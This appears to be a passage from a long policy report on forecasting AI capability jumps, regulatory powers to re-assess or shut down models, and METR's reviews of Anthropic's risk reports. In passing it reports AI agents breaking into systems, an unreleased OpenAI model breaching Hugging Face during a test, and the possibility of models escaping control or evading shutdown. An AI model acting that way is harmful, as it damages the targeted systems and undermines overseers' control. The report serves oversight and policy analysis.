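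Tadepalli also doubts the large speedups staff report. If AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. That calculation assumes a team must be four times as large to work twice as fast. On the same assumption, the sacrifices OpenAI's researchers said they would make imply a speedup of only about 1.3 times, enough to raise the overall pace by 10–12%. Together with the extra computation, that would make the pace about 1.4 times the old one, near the low end of what METR considers plausible. Tadepalli thinks the true speedup is slightly higher than 1.3 times.

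He finds people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", and OpenAI's November data are a good test of that. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. A forecaster who shortened a timeline for the whole industry because of Anthropic's figure should lengthen it somewhat because of OpenAI's. The evidence about Anthropic still stands, so Anthropic still has to assume the faster pace in its risk assessment.

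### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster can revise too far by counting the same evidence more than once, even after weighing each piece correctly. In the three-explanation example, suppose two models had each scored 8 points above the line at month three. If the models are independent, the weight on the doubled slope rises to 64%. If they are two versions of one underlying model, the second score adds little evidence, and the weight should stay near 49%.

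Double counting is harder to notice when the same fact appears in different kinds of evidence. In April, Kokotajlo used Opus 4.6 as a data point for a shorter doubling time, and he also lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder because the model impressed him. Both changes are justified if the model was more useful than its time horizon implied. But if it impressed him mainly because it could do longer tasks, he shortened his forecast twice for the same reason.

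Cotra noted that her estimate of a tenfold speedup "lines up surprisingly well" with the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But the staff's figure is not an independent check on hers, because her calculation starts from METR's result, and METR had considered staff interviews and surveys when it judged how much AI was contributing. Several of the AI Futures Project's extrapolations also share inputs. One extends the staff's reported speedups directly, and another uses them to estimate how research productivity rises with each index point, so the agreement between their dates is weaker confirmation than it seems.

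Mowshowitz's small revision was consistent for this reason. If he had already accepted the companies' claims, a report confirming them could add only an outside check. Someone who had ignored the claims had more to learn from it. Readers can therefore learn little about the strength of the evidence from the size of a revision unless the forecaster also says what he believed before.

### Benchmarks and real work

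Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the error is growing, though he accepts that the scores have risen as fast as the benchmarks' makers say. His objection applies to almost every forecast described so far, because they extrapolate from tests.

Many forecasters convert index scores into time horizons using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months, and at 30 points a year, it doubles every two months. For current models, the rule gives 80% horizons 33 times as long as Naam's figure for real research tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario (Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, 2025) is too high by a factor of more than 100.

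Naam says the gap exists partly because the benchmarks rely on tasks that a computer can mark. METR had expected some gap, because it times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times as fast.

A forecast depends less on the size of the gap than on whether it is growing. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real-work horizons would trail benchmark horizons by about 20 months. If real-work horizons doubled only every eight months, the same five doublings would take 40 months, and the benchmark horizons would have moved further ahead in the meantime. Naam infers that the gap is widening from the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October, which is a short period for measuring a trend.

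Greenblatt disagrees on both points. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are shorter than on METR's suite by a factor of only two or three, and that the gap isn't growing rapidly. He admits that he underestimated models on tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check. He had expected them to manage such tasks at about four times the length of METR's, but the factor now seems to be around 20.

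Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of success rate. Judging by OpenAI's figures, the tasks its agents complete half the time are about eight times as long as those they complete 80% of the time. For Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, the ratio was about four. At a 50% success rate, Naam's gap would therefore be about half as large, but still well above Greenblatt's estimate.

Forecasters should choose the measure closest to the question they want to answer. Records of real work are the better basis for predicting when AI will run a research project. For attacks on computer networks, where success is easier to check, Greenblatt's factor of 20 suggests that even METR's horizons may be too short.

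### Deciding beforehand what would change the forecast

Forecasters, like developers, can explain away a surprising score or read too much into it. They can protect themselves by writing down, before the next result, how they would respond to each possible value. Here is such a list for the three-explanation example, made just after the first jump:

| Next model, points above the old line | Outlier | Level shift | Doubled slope | Forecast for month six |
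|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 4% | 91% | 5% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 0% | 51% | 49% | 9.2 |
| 11 | 0% | 5% | 95% | 12.7 |

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) what they would predict if certain test results came in. In one question, participants had to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027, and estimate how likely it was that progress would then become more than three times as fast. Answers like these show which results would change people's minds and which would leave them disagreeing.

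The indicators on the list need exact values. In the spring Todd named several to watch over the next three months, including Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon. He expected about six hours if the model was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied. The result was four hours, short of his figure but about four times the horizon of Opus 4.6, and he had not said how he would interpret a value in between. He also planned to watch whether the next one or two big releases were above the trend. Claude Opus 4.8, released at the end of May, did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. That favoured the milder explanations until METR disclosed the scores of models that outsiders could not see. A forecaster who relies on public releases should therefore give some weight to the possibility that progress is faster inside the companies.

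Long-range forecasts need intermediate milestones so that people can check them before it is too late to matter. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had been more precise and had included earlier milestones. He then works out what would have to happen before then for the prediction to come true.

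Forecasters can also use such a list to check their consistency. The possible forecasts in the last column, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to the forecaster's current forecast, which is 4.8 points in this example. If every result on the list would shorten a timeline, the forecaster already has reason to shorten it.

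## What regulators can require and do

A developer can retest its own model on the day it notices a jump in capability, but a regulator first has to hear about the jump. The regulator then needs a new assessment, which usually only the developer can produce, and it may have to restrict the model before that assessment is ready. As of early December 2026, European law gives regulators some power to do all of this, while American and British law give them much less.

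### Finding out

Lawmakers usually base reporting duties on something easy to establish, such as a set amount of computation, a release or an accident. Capability can jump without any of these.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the earliest notice. Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission should hear of a new model before it is finished. But the Commission learns only that the model is large, not whether it is exceptionally capable, and companies don't have to report a jump in capability that comes from a better harness.

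The main US law in force is California's *SB 53*, signed in 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The law sets no deadline for reporting a jump in capability that happens between two summaries.

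Incident reporting has firmer deadlines. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). But Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the definition of such an incident as a high bar. In September Newsom asked his agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the summer's break-ins by AI agents. His request suggests that the current law doesn't clearly cover them.

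New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

| Law | What starts the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training will pass the systemic-risk threshold | 2 weeks |
| EU Code of Practice | The reasons for accepting a model's risk no longer hold | Before release if the developer changed the model, otherwise a "reasonable" time |
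| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | On or before release |
| California SB 53 | An assessment of internal use | Every 3 months, or the developer's own schedule |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |

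Only the second row responds to a jump in capability as such, and then only if the jump undermines the developer's earlier argument.

### Obtaining a new assessment

That row comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the company considers a model's risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. For its most capable models on the market, it must also update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. METR's template for an imaginary developer follows the same pattern.

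This trigger suits a step change because it depends on the safety argument instead of the model's version number. The drawback is that the company judges its own argument. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to check it under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model through the company's interface or even by accessing the source code.

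California requires a new public report when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Each large developer decides when a modification is substantial and must explain how it decides in its safety framework, so a company could treat a large gain from fine-tuning as routine. The state can't order a new assessment, but the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a company that breaks the law.

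Federal agencies depend on developers' cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June directed them to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. In September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is also voluntary.

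Britain has strong AI testers, but they lack legal powers. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that a parliamentary committee found that developers work with the AI Security Institute voluntarily, and that regulators cannot test a model before its release or prevent that release.

### Restricting use

The Commission again has the strongest powers. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also require safety measures once its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

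California can't order a model to be shut down, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. State officials would have to persuade the developer to do it, or sue over harm that had already occurred. In November, the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

Even a cooperative company may be unable to comply. At a hearing before British MPs in October, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to act if the security services or the AI Security Institute showed that a model was dangerous. But TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that the companies don't always control a model that someone else hosts. A regulator that wants to stop such a model also needs a way to reach the host.

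### A jump that stays inside the company

Suppose a large Californian developer that has signed the EU Code is training a new model. On day 0, tests show that the model is far better than expected at attacking networks. Staff start using it the same day. The company releases it on day 60, and nothing goes wrong in between.

| Who | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | That a large model is in training | Probably before day 0 |
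| European Commission | The company's case for accepting the risk | About day 60 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the risk from internal use, if the company has assessed it | Between day 0 and about day 90 |
| The public | The company's release report | Day 60 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever the company chooses to share | Any time, or never |

California is the most likely to learn of the jump before release, but that depends on when the company's next summary is due. If the jump comes at a random point in a three-month reporting cycle, there is a one-in-three chance that no summary falls due during the two months of internal use. A company that reports less often would be even less likely to report in time. The summary may also omit the new model if the company hasn't yet assessed it, because the law requires summaries only of assessments that exist.

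The California Legislature exempted these summaries, along with incident reports, from the state's public-records law, so the public would learn nothing from the state even if a summary arrived on day 1. The exemption protects trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but it leaves customers and other governments relying on the old public assessment.

The EU's position is less certain. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which would seem to cover the two months. But recital 97, which helps courts interpret the Act, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Even if the obligations did apply then, the Commission would have to know that it should ask. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would not start, because there was no incident.

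This hypothetical case closely resembles Anthropic's six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview. Companies may tell governments about such models voluntarily, but the law would give the regulator the least information during the period when a provisional assessment matters most.

### What the proposals of November 2026 would change

In *Guardrails for Growth*, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes that any material change in the capabilities, safeguards or use of a high-risk system should trigger a re-assessment. Developers would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Society for Computers & Law summarises the report in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

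The committee also wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, with power to pause high-risk training and testing, block a release and suspend a service. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk society should accept. MPs had heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The new safeguards would apply during development, so in the example above the duty to re-assess would start on day 0. The summary doesn't give a deadline in days, and a company required to re-assess "promptly" could easily take the whole two months.

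The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has taken some steps in that direction. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that on 30 November he called for companies to report incidents and for independent experts to assess how they manage risk. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but none of these steps yet gives regulators new powers.

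California's proposals depend more on someone being able to notice a jump in capability. Newsom published them on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Licensed verification organisations would do the testing and give state regulators their unredacted findings. In the example, these organisations could tell the state within days of the first surprising result, but only if their instructions require them to report a jump immediately.

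CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other changes. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state could limit the use of AI to design AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development. METR attributed Anthropic's jump largely to AI assistance, so a sharp rise in that computation could warn the state of a similar jump before any test result did.

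The state could also order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that companies would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers and that independent bodies would regularly test those procedures. According to the state's report, models already running on independent outside servers would still be hard to stop.

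These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass them. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom has drafted legislation and wants a vote before he leaves office. Lawmakers return on 7 December. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has also promised to put incident reporting and shutdown authority into law.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The top tier covers companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, according to the commentator amuse in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.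 These companies would have to hire licensed verifiers for continuing assessment, including of their internal use of models.

As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so it could have blocked much of California's plan. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

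Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what form AI legislation will take and that states may move faster. A rival bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make companies give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release or after a substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to review it and could extend that by another 30. If the developer in the example still wanted to release on day 60, it would have to give the agency access by day 30. That would halve the government's wait, but only because the company planned a release. The agency might never see a model that stayed inside the company, depending on how the final rules define deployment.

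A citizens' initiative filed in California would require developers to notify a new state commission before expanding what their systems can do, according to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* adds that the commission could delay an expansion in limited circumstances. Developers can give advance notice of planned gains but not of a jump they didn't expect, so such a rule would also need a deadline that runs from the first test result.

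### When the power to stop would begin

The proposed stop powers differ most in how much evidence they require and who has to be convinced. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, another bill in Congress, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other agencies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began inside a test with an unreleased model. The bill therefore might not have covered the breach that prompted it, and it would not cover the jump in the example.

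A company that defied an emergency order under this bill would pay up to $20 million a day. For any company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue, that is less than a day's revenue. Shutting down one model wouldn't cost a company all its revenue, but the largest developers might still find it cheaper to pay the penalty for a few days than to comply.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would grant a narrower power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent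 risk of this kind.

California would let the order take effect before a court considers it, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court first. Anthropic's approach better protects companies against a mistaken or political order, but California's is safer if harm could occur within hours. A law could combine them by letting an official impose a short stop that lapses unless a judge extends it.

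But both legal tests require something close to proof of imminent danger, which is seldom available just after a jump in capability. After its first tests of Astra, OpenAI knew only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. On that evidence, a Californian official would have struggled to justify a shutdown, and a federal judge would probably have refused one. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, makes a similar criticism of the FRONTIER Act and wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

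The Commons committee's standard is easier to meet, since a regulator could restrict a system if its risks "cannot be adequately controlled". The regulator could then temporarily limit the system's users or tools while testing continues. It should have to state when each limit ends and what evidence would lift it, because the lower standard also makes it easier to restrict a harmless model.

### Objections and replies

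Industry's first objection is the cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. It covers state AI laws in general (legislatures enacted 131 in 2025), so it is of little use for judging the cost of making a few very large developers re-assess a model.

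The association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a stronger argument at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), where he warned that conflicting state rules weigh most heavily on small businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could match the strongest state protections in a national law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI." At the AI Security Institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in three years.

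Amuse argues that a law can stop a company simply because too few people are qualified to inspect its models. If three firms do all the assessments and each appointment takes nine months, the delay is in effect a ban. The FRONTIER Act would apply continuing verification only to the largest companies and have a federal watchdog examine the market for assessors every year. These provisions help with routine reviews, but after a jump in capability, several developers may need the same few cyber experts in the same week, so a regulator would also need a rule for who goes first.

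Governments may lack the expertise to judge what they receive. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American AI institute at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's. California's approach is to license private verifiers, but companies that choose their own verifiers can choose lenient ones. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. California's advisers therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Gottheimer doubts that private testers can replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

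None of these proposals fully resolves the conflict between disclosure and secrecy. A detailed report on a new model's hacking ability may itself be dangerous, and it will certainly interest competitors. California would give regulators everything and decide separately what to publish. The state could then act on evidence the public can't see, but the public would have to trust the state as well as the company. Publishing the date and general subject of every re-assessment would reveal little to attackers and would at least warn people that the previous assessment may be out of date.

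The objection with the most political support is that a country with strict rules will fall behind. Trump has made winning the race against China a priority and dismisses international limits. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* that the United States is more likely to fall behind if it waits for a major accident and then regulates. This is plausible but untested, and Clark's company would be subject to the rules. How much a rule slows developers depends on what it requires. A duty to send existing test results to a regulator within 48 hours would hardly delay anyone, while a 60-day review of every major model could erase much of a developer's lead. Britain hopes to reduce the risk of falling behind through an international agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but the Commons committee insists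 that ministers shouldn't wait for one.

### How Britain's financial supervisors responded to Mythos Preview

Supervisors of an exposed industry can make its firms, such as banks and insurers, prepare for attackers who use a new model, but they can't require anything of the company that built it. British financial authorities had to do this after Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

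UK authorities began by issuing warnings. That month Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said the model posed major cybersecurity risks, CNA reported. On 15 May, 38 days after the results came out, the Bank, the finance ministry and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in a joint statement that current models already surpassed skilled practitioners at cyberattacks, and worked faster and at lower cost. They told firms to plan for this.

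The authorities in effect told the industry that its old assumptions about attackers no longer held, but they did not change firms' legal duties. Maddox, Lee and Hirst, of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, explain that the statement reinforced the expectation that firms would use their existing risk procedures. In their reading, boards should check whether current controls are still adequate, and firms should fix flaws faster, reassess their suppliers and test scenarios in which an attacker exploits several weaknesses at once.

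In July Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, went further, though on a different danger. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* that he called for a review of whether general-purpose models should come under financial regulation, because more than a quarter of British consumers trust them for financial advice. He also warned that dependence on a few technology providers could put the whole system at risk. His call gave the FCA no new power over the models' developers.

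The next major step came on 2 September, 148 days after Anthropic's results, when the FCA published a review of how firms were using and preparing for such models, and the Bank published an article on building harnesses for cyber defence. According to Mondaq, firms said that the harness mattered more to them than the model, and that AI was finding flaws faster than their staff could fix them. For example, if a model reports 500 possible flaws and experts dismiss 80% of them, 100 remain. A team that can repair ten a week needs ten weeks to fix them, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws in that time.

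The September publications gave firms much more practical detail than the May statement but, like it, set no new rules. Going by the AI Security Institute's doubling time, the cyber tasks that models could complete had roughly doubled in length between April and September. At the end of November, Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Greater awareness may account for some of the increase, but firms that waited for September's detail before starting had lost time as the threat grew.

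The authorities could respond within weeks because they already supervised the firms and had rules they could cite. Under FCA rules, many firms must review their list of important services at least once a year and after a material change to their business or market. Whether a stronger attacker counts as a change in the market is debatable, so the May statement helped by making the expectation clear.

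Australia's rules contain a more direct trigger for re-assessment. Since July 2019, its prudential regulator, APRA, has applied a standard called CPS 234 to banks, insurers and pension funds. It requires them to test their security controls at a frequency that reflects how quickly vulnerabilities and threats change. A firm must also notify APRA within ten business days if it finds a material weakness that it doesn't expect to fix in good time. An Australian bank therefore had a legal reason to reconsider its testing as soon as it learned what Mythos Preview could do, without waiting for a regulator to issue a statement. But firms decide for themselves how fast threats are changing, so a supervisor still has to check whether they noticed the jump in capability.

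## Judging someone else's re-assessment

Most people who rely on a risk assessment, such as regulators and board members, did not help write it. They receive it from the company that built the model, which usually holds most of the evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show what a careful outsider can find in such a document. Two reviews, from May and November 2026, cover the danger that AI will automate research. Both times METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But in May it found that Anthropic's argument did not support that conclusion, and in November it doubted that Anthropic's models were still below the company's own warning threshold.

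### Sixteen answers to one question

In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the model was not close to automating AI research, or any other research that could cause a catastrophe. Because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

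METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Even if everyone had chosen it, the true chance could have been almost 50%, so the answers could not show that the risk was very low.

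Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR left the issue out of an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

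Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. Suppose eight of 16 employees think a model qualifies, but two people on each side misread the question and give the wrong answer. The survey still shows eight yeses and eight noes. If the company then speaks only to the eight who answered yes, it corrects the two mistaken yeses but not the two mistaken noes, and reports six in favour instead of eight. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations. It had no reason to think the company had applied strong pressure, and it rated this problem as minor.

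The wording could also have influenced the answers. The survey opened by telling employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The table with the main question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it could do. It considered the small number of replies a minor issue. More replies would help average out individual mistakes, but not a mistake that most of the staff shared.

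METR found two gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields without showing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. It also assumed that the risk would stay low as long as research was not fully automated. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up progress by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research.

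METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating research in a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. A reader can't count on such outside evidence after a jump in capability, because the company may be using the new model only internally, which leaves no public record. In that case, the quality of the company's own argument matters much more.

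### A threshold with more than one reading

In its next report, published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the website rud.is, noted that Anthropic was less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

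Doubling the pace of AI progress matters because it can meet a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of version 3.1, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. Either AI can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the second.

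The threshold is meant to give early warning. Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic reaches it, the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal. METR could therefore agree that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk and still think it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. But if a company is slow to recognise that it has crossed the threshold, it may not have these safeguards in place in time.

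METR's later estimate was a pace 1.9 times the old one, with AI causing about 80% of the increase. Whether that amounts to a doubling caused by AI depends on how the reader counts:

| Way of counting | Multiple of the old pace |
|---|---|
| The whole increase | 1.9 |
| AI's share only, at 80% | 1.7 |
| AI's share only, if it was 60% in July | 1.5 |
| The whole increase, against an old pace of 18 points a year instead of 15 | 1.6 |

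The figures in the last two rows are invented, but both questions apply to the actual case. METR thought AI's contribution had grown over time, so AI's share in July may have been smaller than in October. The baseline matters because Anthropic's policy uses the fastest earlier progress made without much help from AI, while METR used progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slower.

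None of these figures reaches two, but METR's range of uncertainty extends well above it. If the true pace were three times the old one, as METR thought possible, AI's 80% share of the increase would by itself make progress 2.6 times as fast as before. The summary of version 3.1 gives doubling only as an example of dramatic acceleration, so someone could reasonably decide 1.9 was enough. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

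Chan and Huamani reproduce a statement of 5 November in which Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, promised to report within weeks on the company's status under it. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but it based this partly on models it expected to build, so the announcement doesn't settle whether the July models had already met it. A regulator would need to know, because the answer determines whether the promised safeguards were due in July or November.

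### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR had limited access for its earlier reviews. For the May review, Anthropic answered questions and shared a supplement describing its evidence. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, but did neither. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could again redact the review or veto its publication, and again removed nothing.

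From August to October, METR had much more access for its study of the pace of research at Anthropic. According to METR's summary, which thezvi reproduces, it saw scores for unreleased models, records of computation and of improvements in training methods, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. Its team also met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers who METR believed knew the most about measuring the acceleration.

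METR's interviews with employees still excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included the detailed description of METR's access and, according to thezvi, its analysis of what might slow further progress. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing secrets.

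Anthropic removed the most from the review in which METR had seen the most. A statement that a company made no redactions is therefore weak evidence of openness, because the reviewer may have seen little worth hiding. Readers need to know what the reviewer could see and how much of it the company let the reviewer publish.

McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. The information was commercially sensitive, and publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger that METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His second reason is strong for details of a training method that competitors could copy, but weaker for evidence such as the wording of a staff survey, which would help readers judge the answers without helping anyone train a model.

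Showing the evidence to more reviewers also carries some risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

Critics object that the public has to trust METR's judgement. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of rapid AI self-improvement who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra herself said that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. METR largely agrees, and acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that outsiders could not assess it. Its team disagreed about what the evidence meant, so another competent reviewer might have reached a different conclusion from the same files.

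How much a redacted report should change a reader's mind depends on how far the reader trusts the reviewer's judgment. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that the July models had crossed the threshold, and believes METR would call a crossing plausible 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. METR's verdict that a crossing was plausible then raises the chance to 63%. For a second reader, who starts at the same 30% but thinks METR would say this 50% of the time even without a crossing, the chance rises only to 41%. If both readers could see the redacted evidence, they could debate what it shows rather than how reliable METR is.

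A second reviewer could check the full report in confidence, which would reduce dependence on one organisation without giving competitors the details. thezvi goes further and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Evaluators inside the companies

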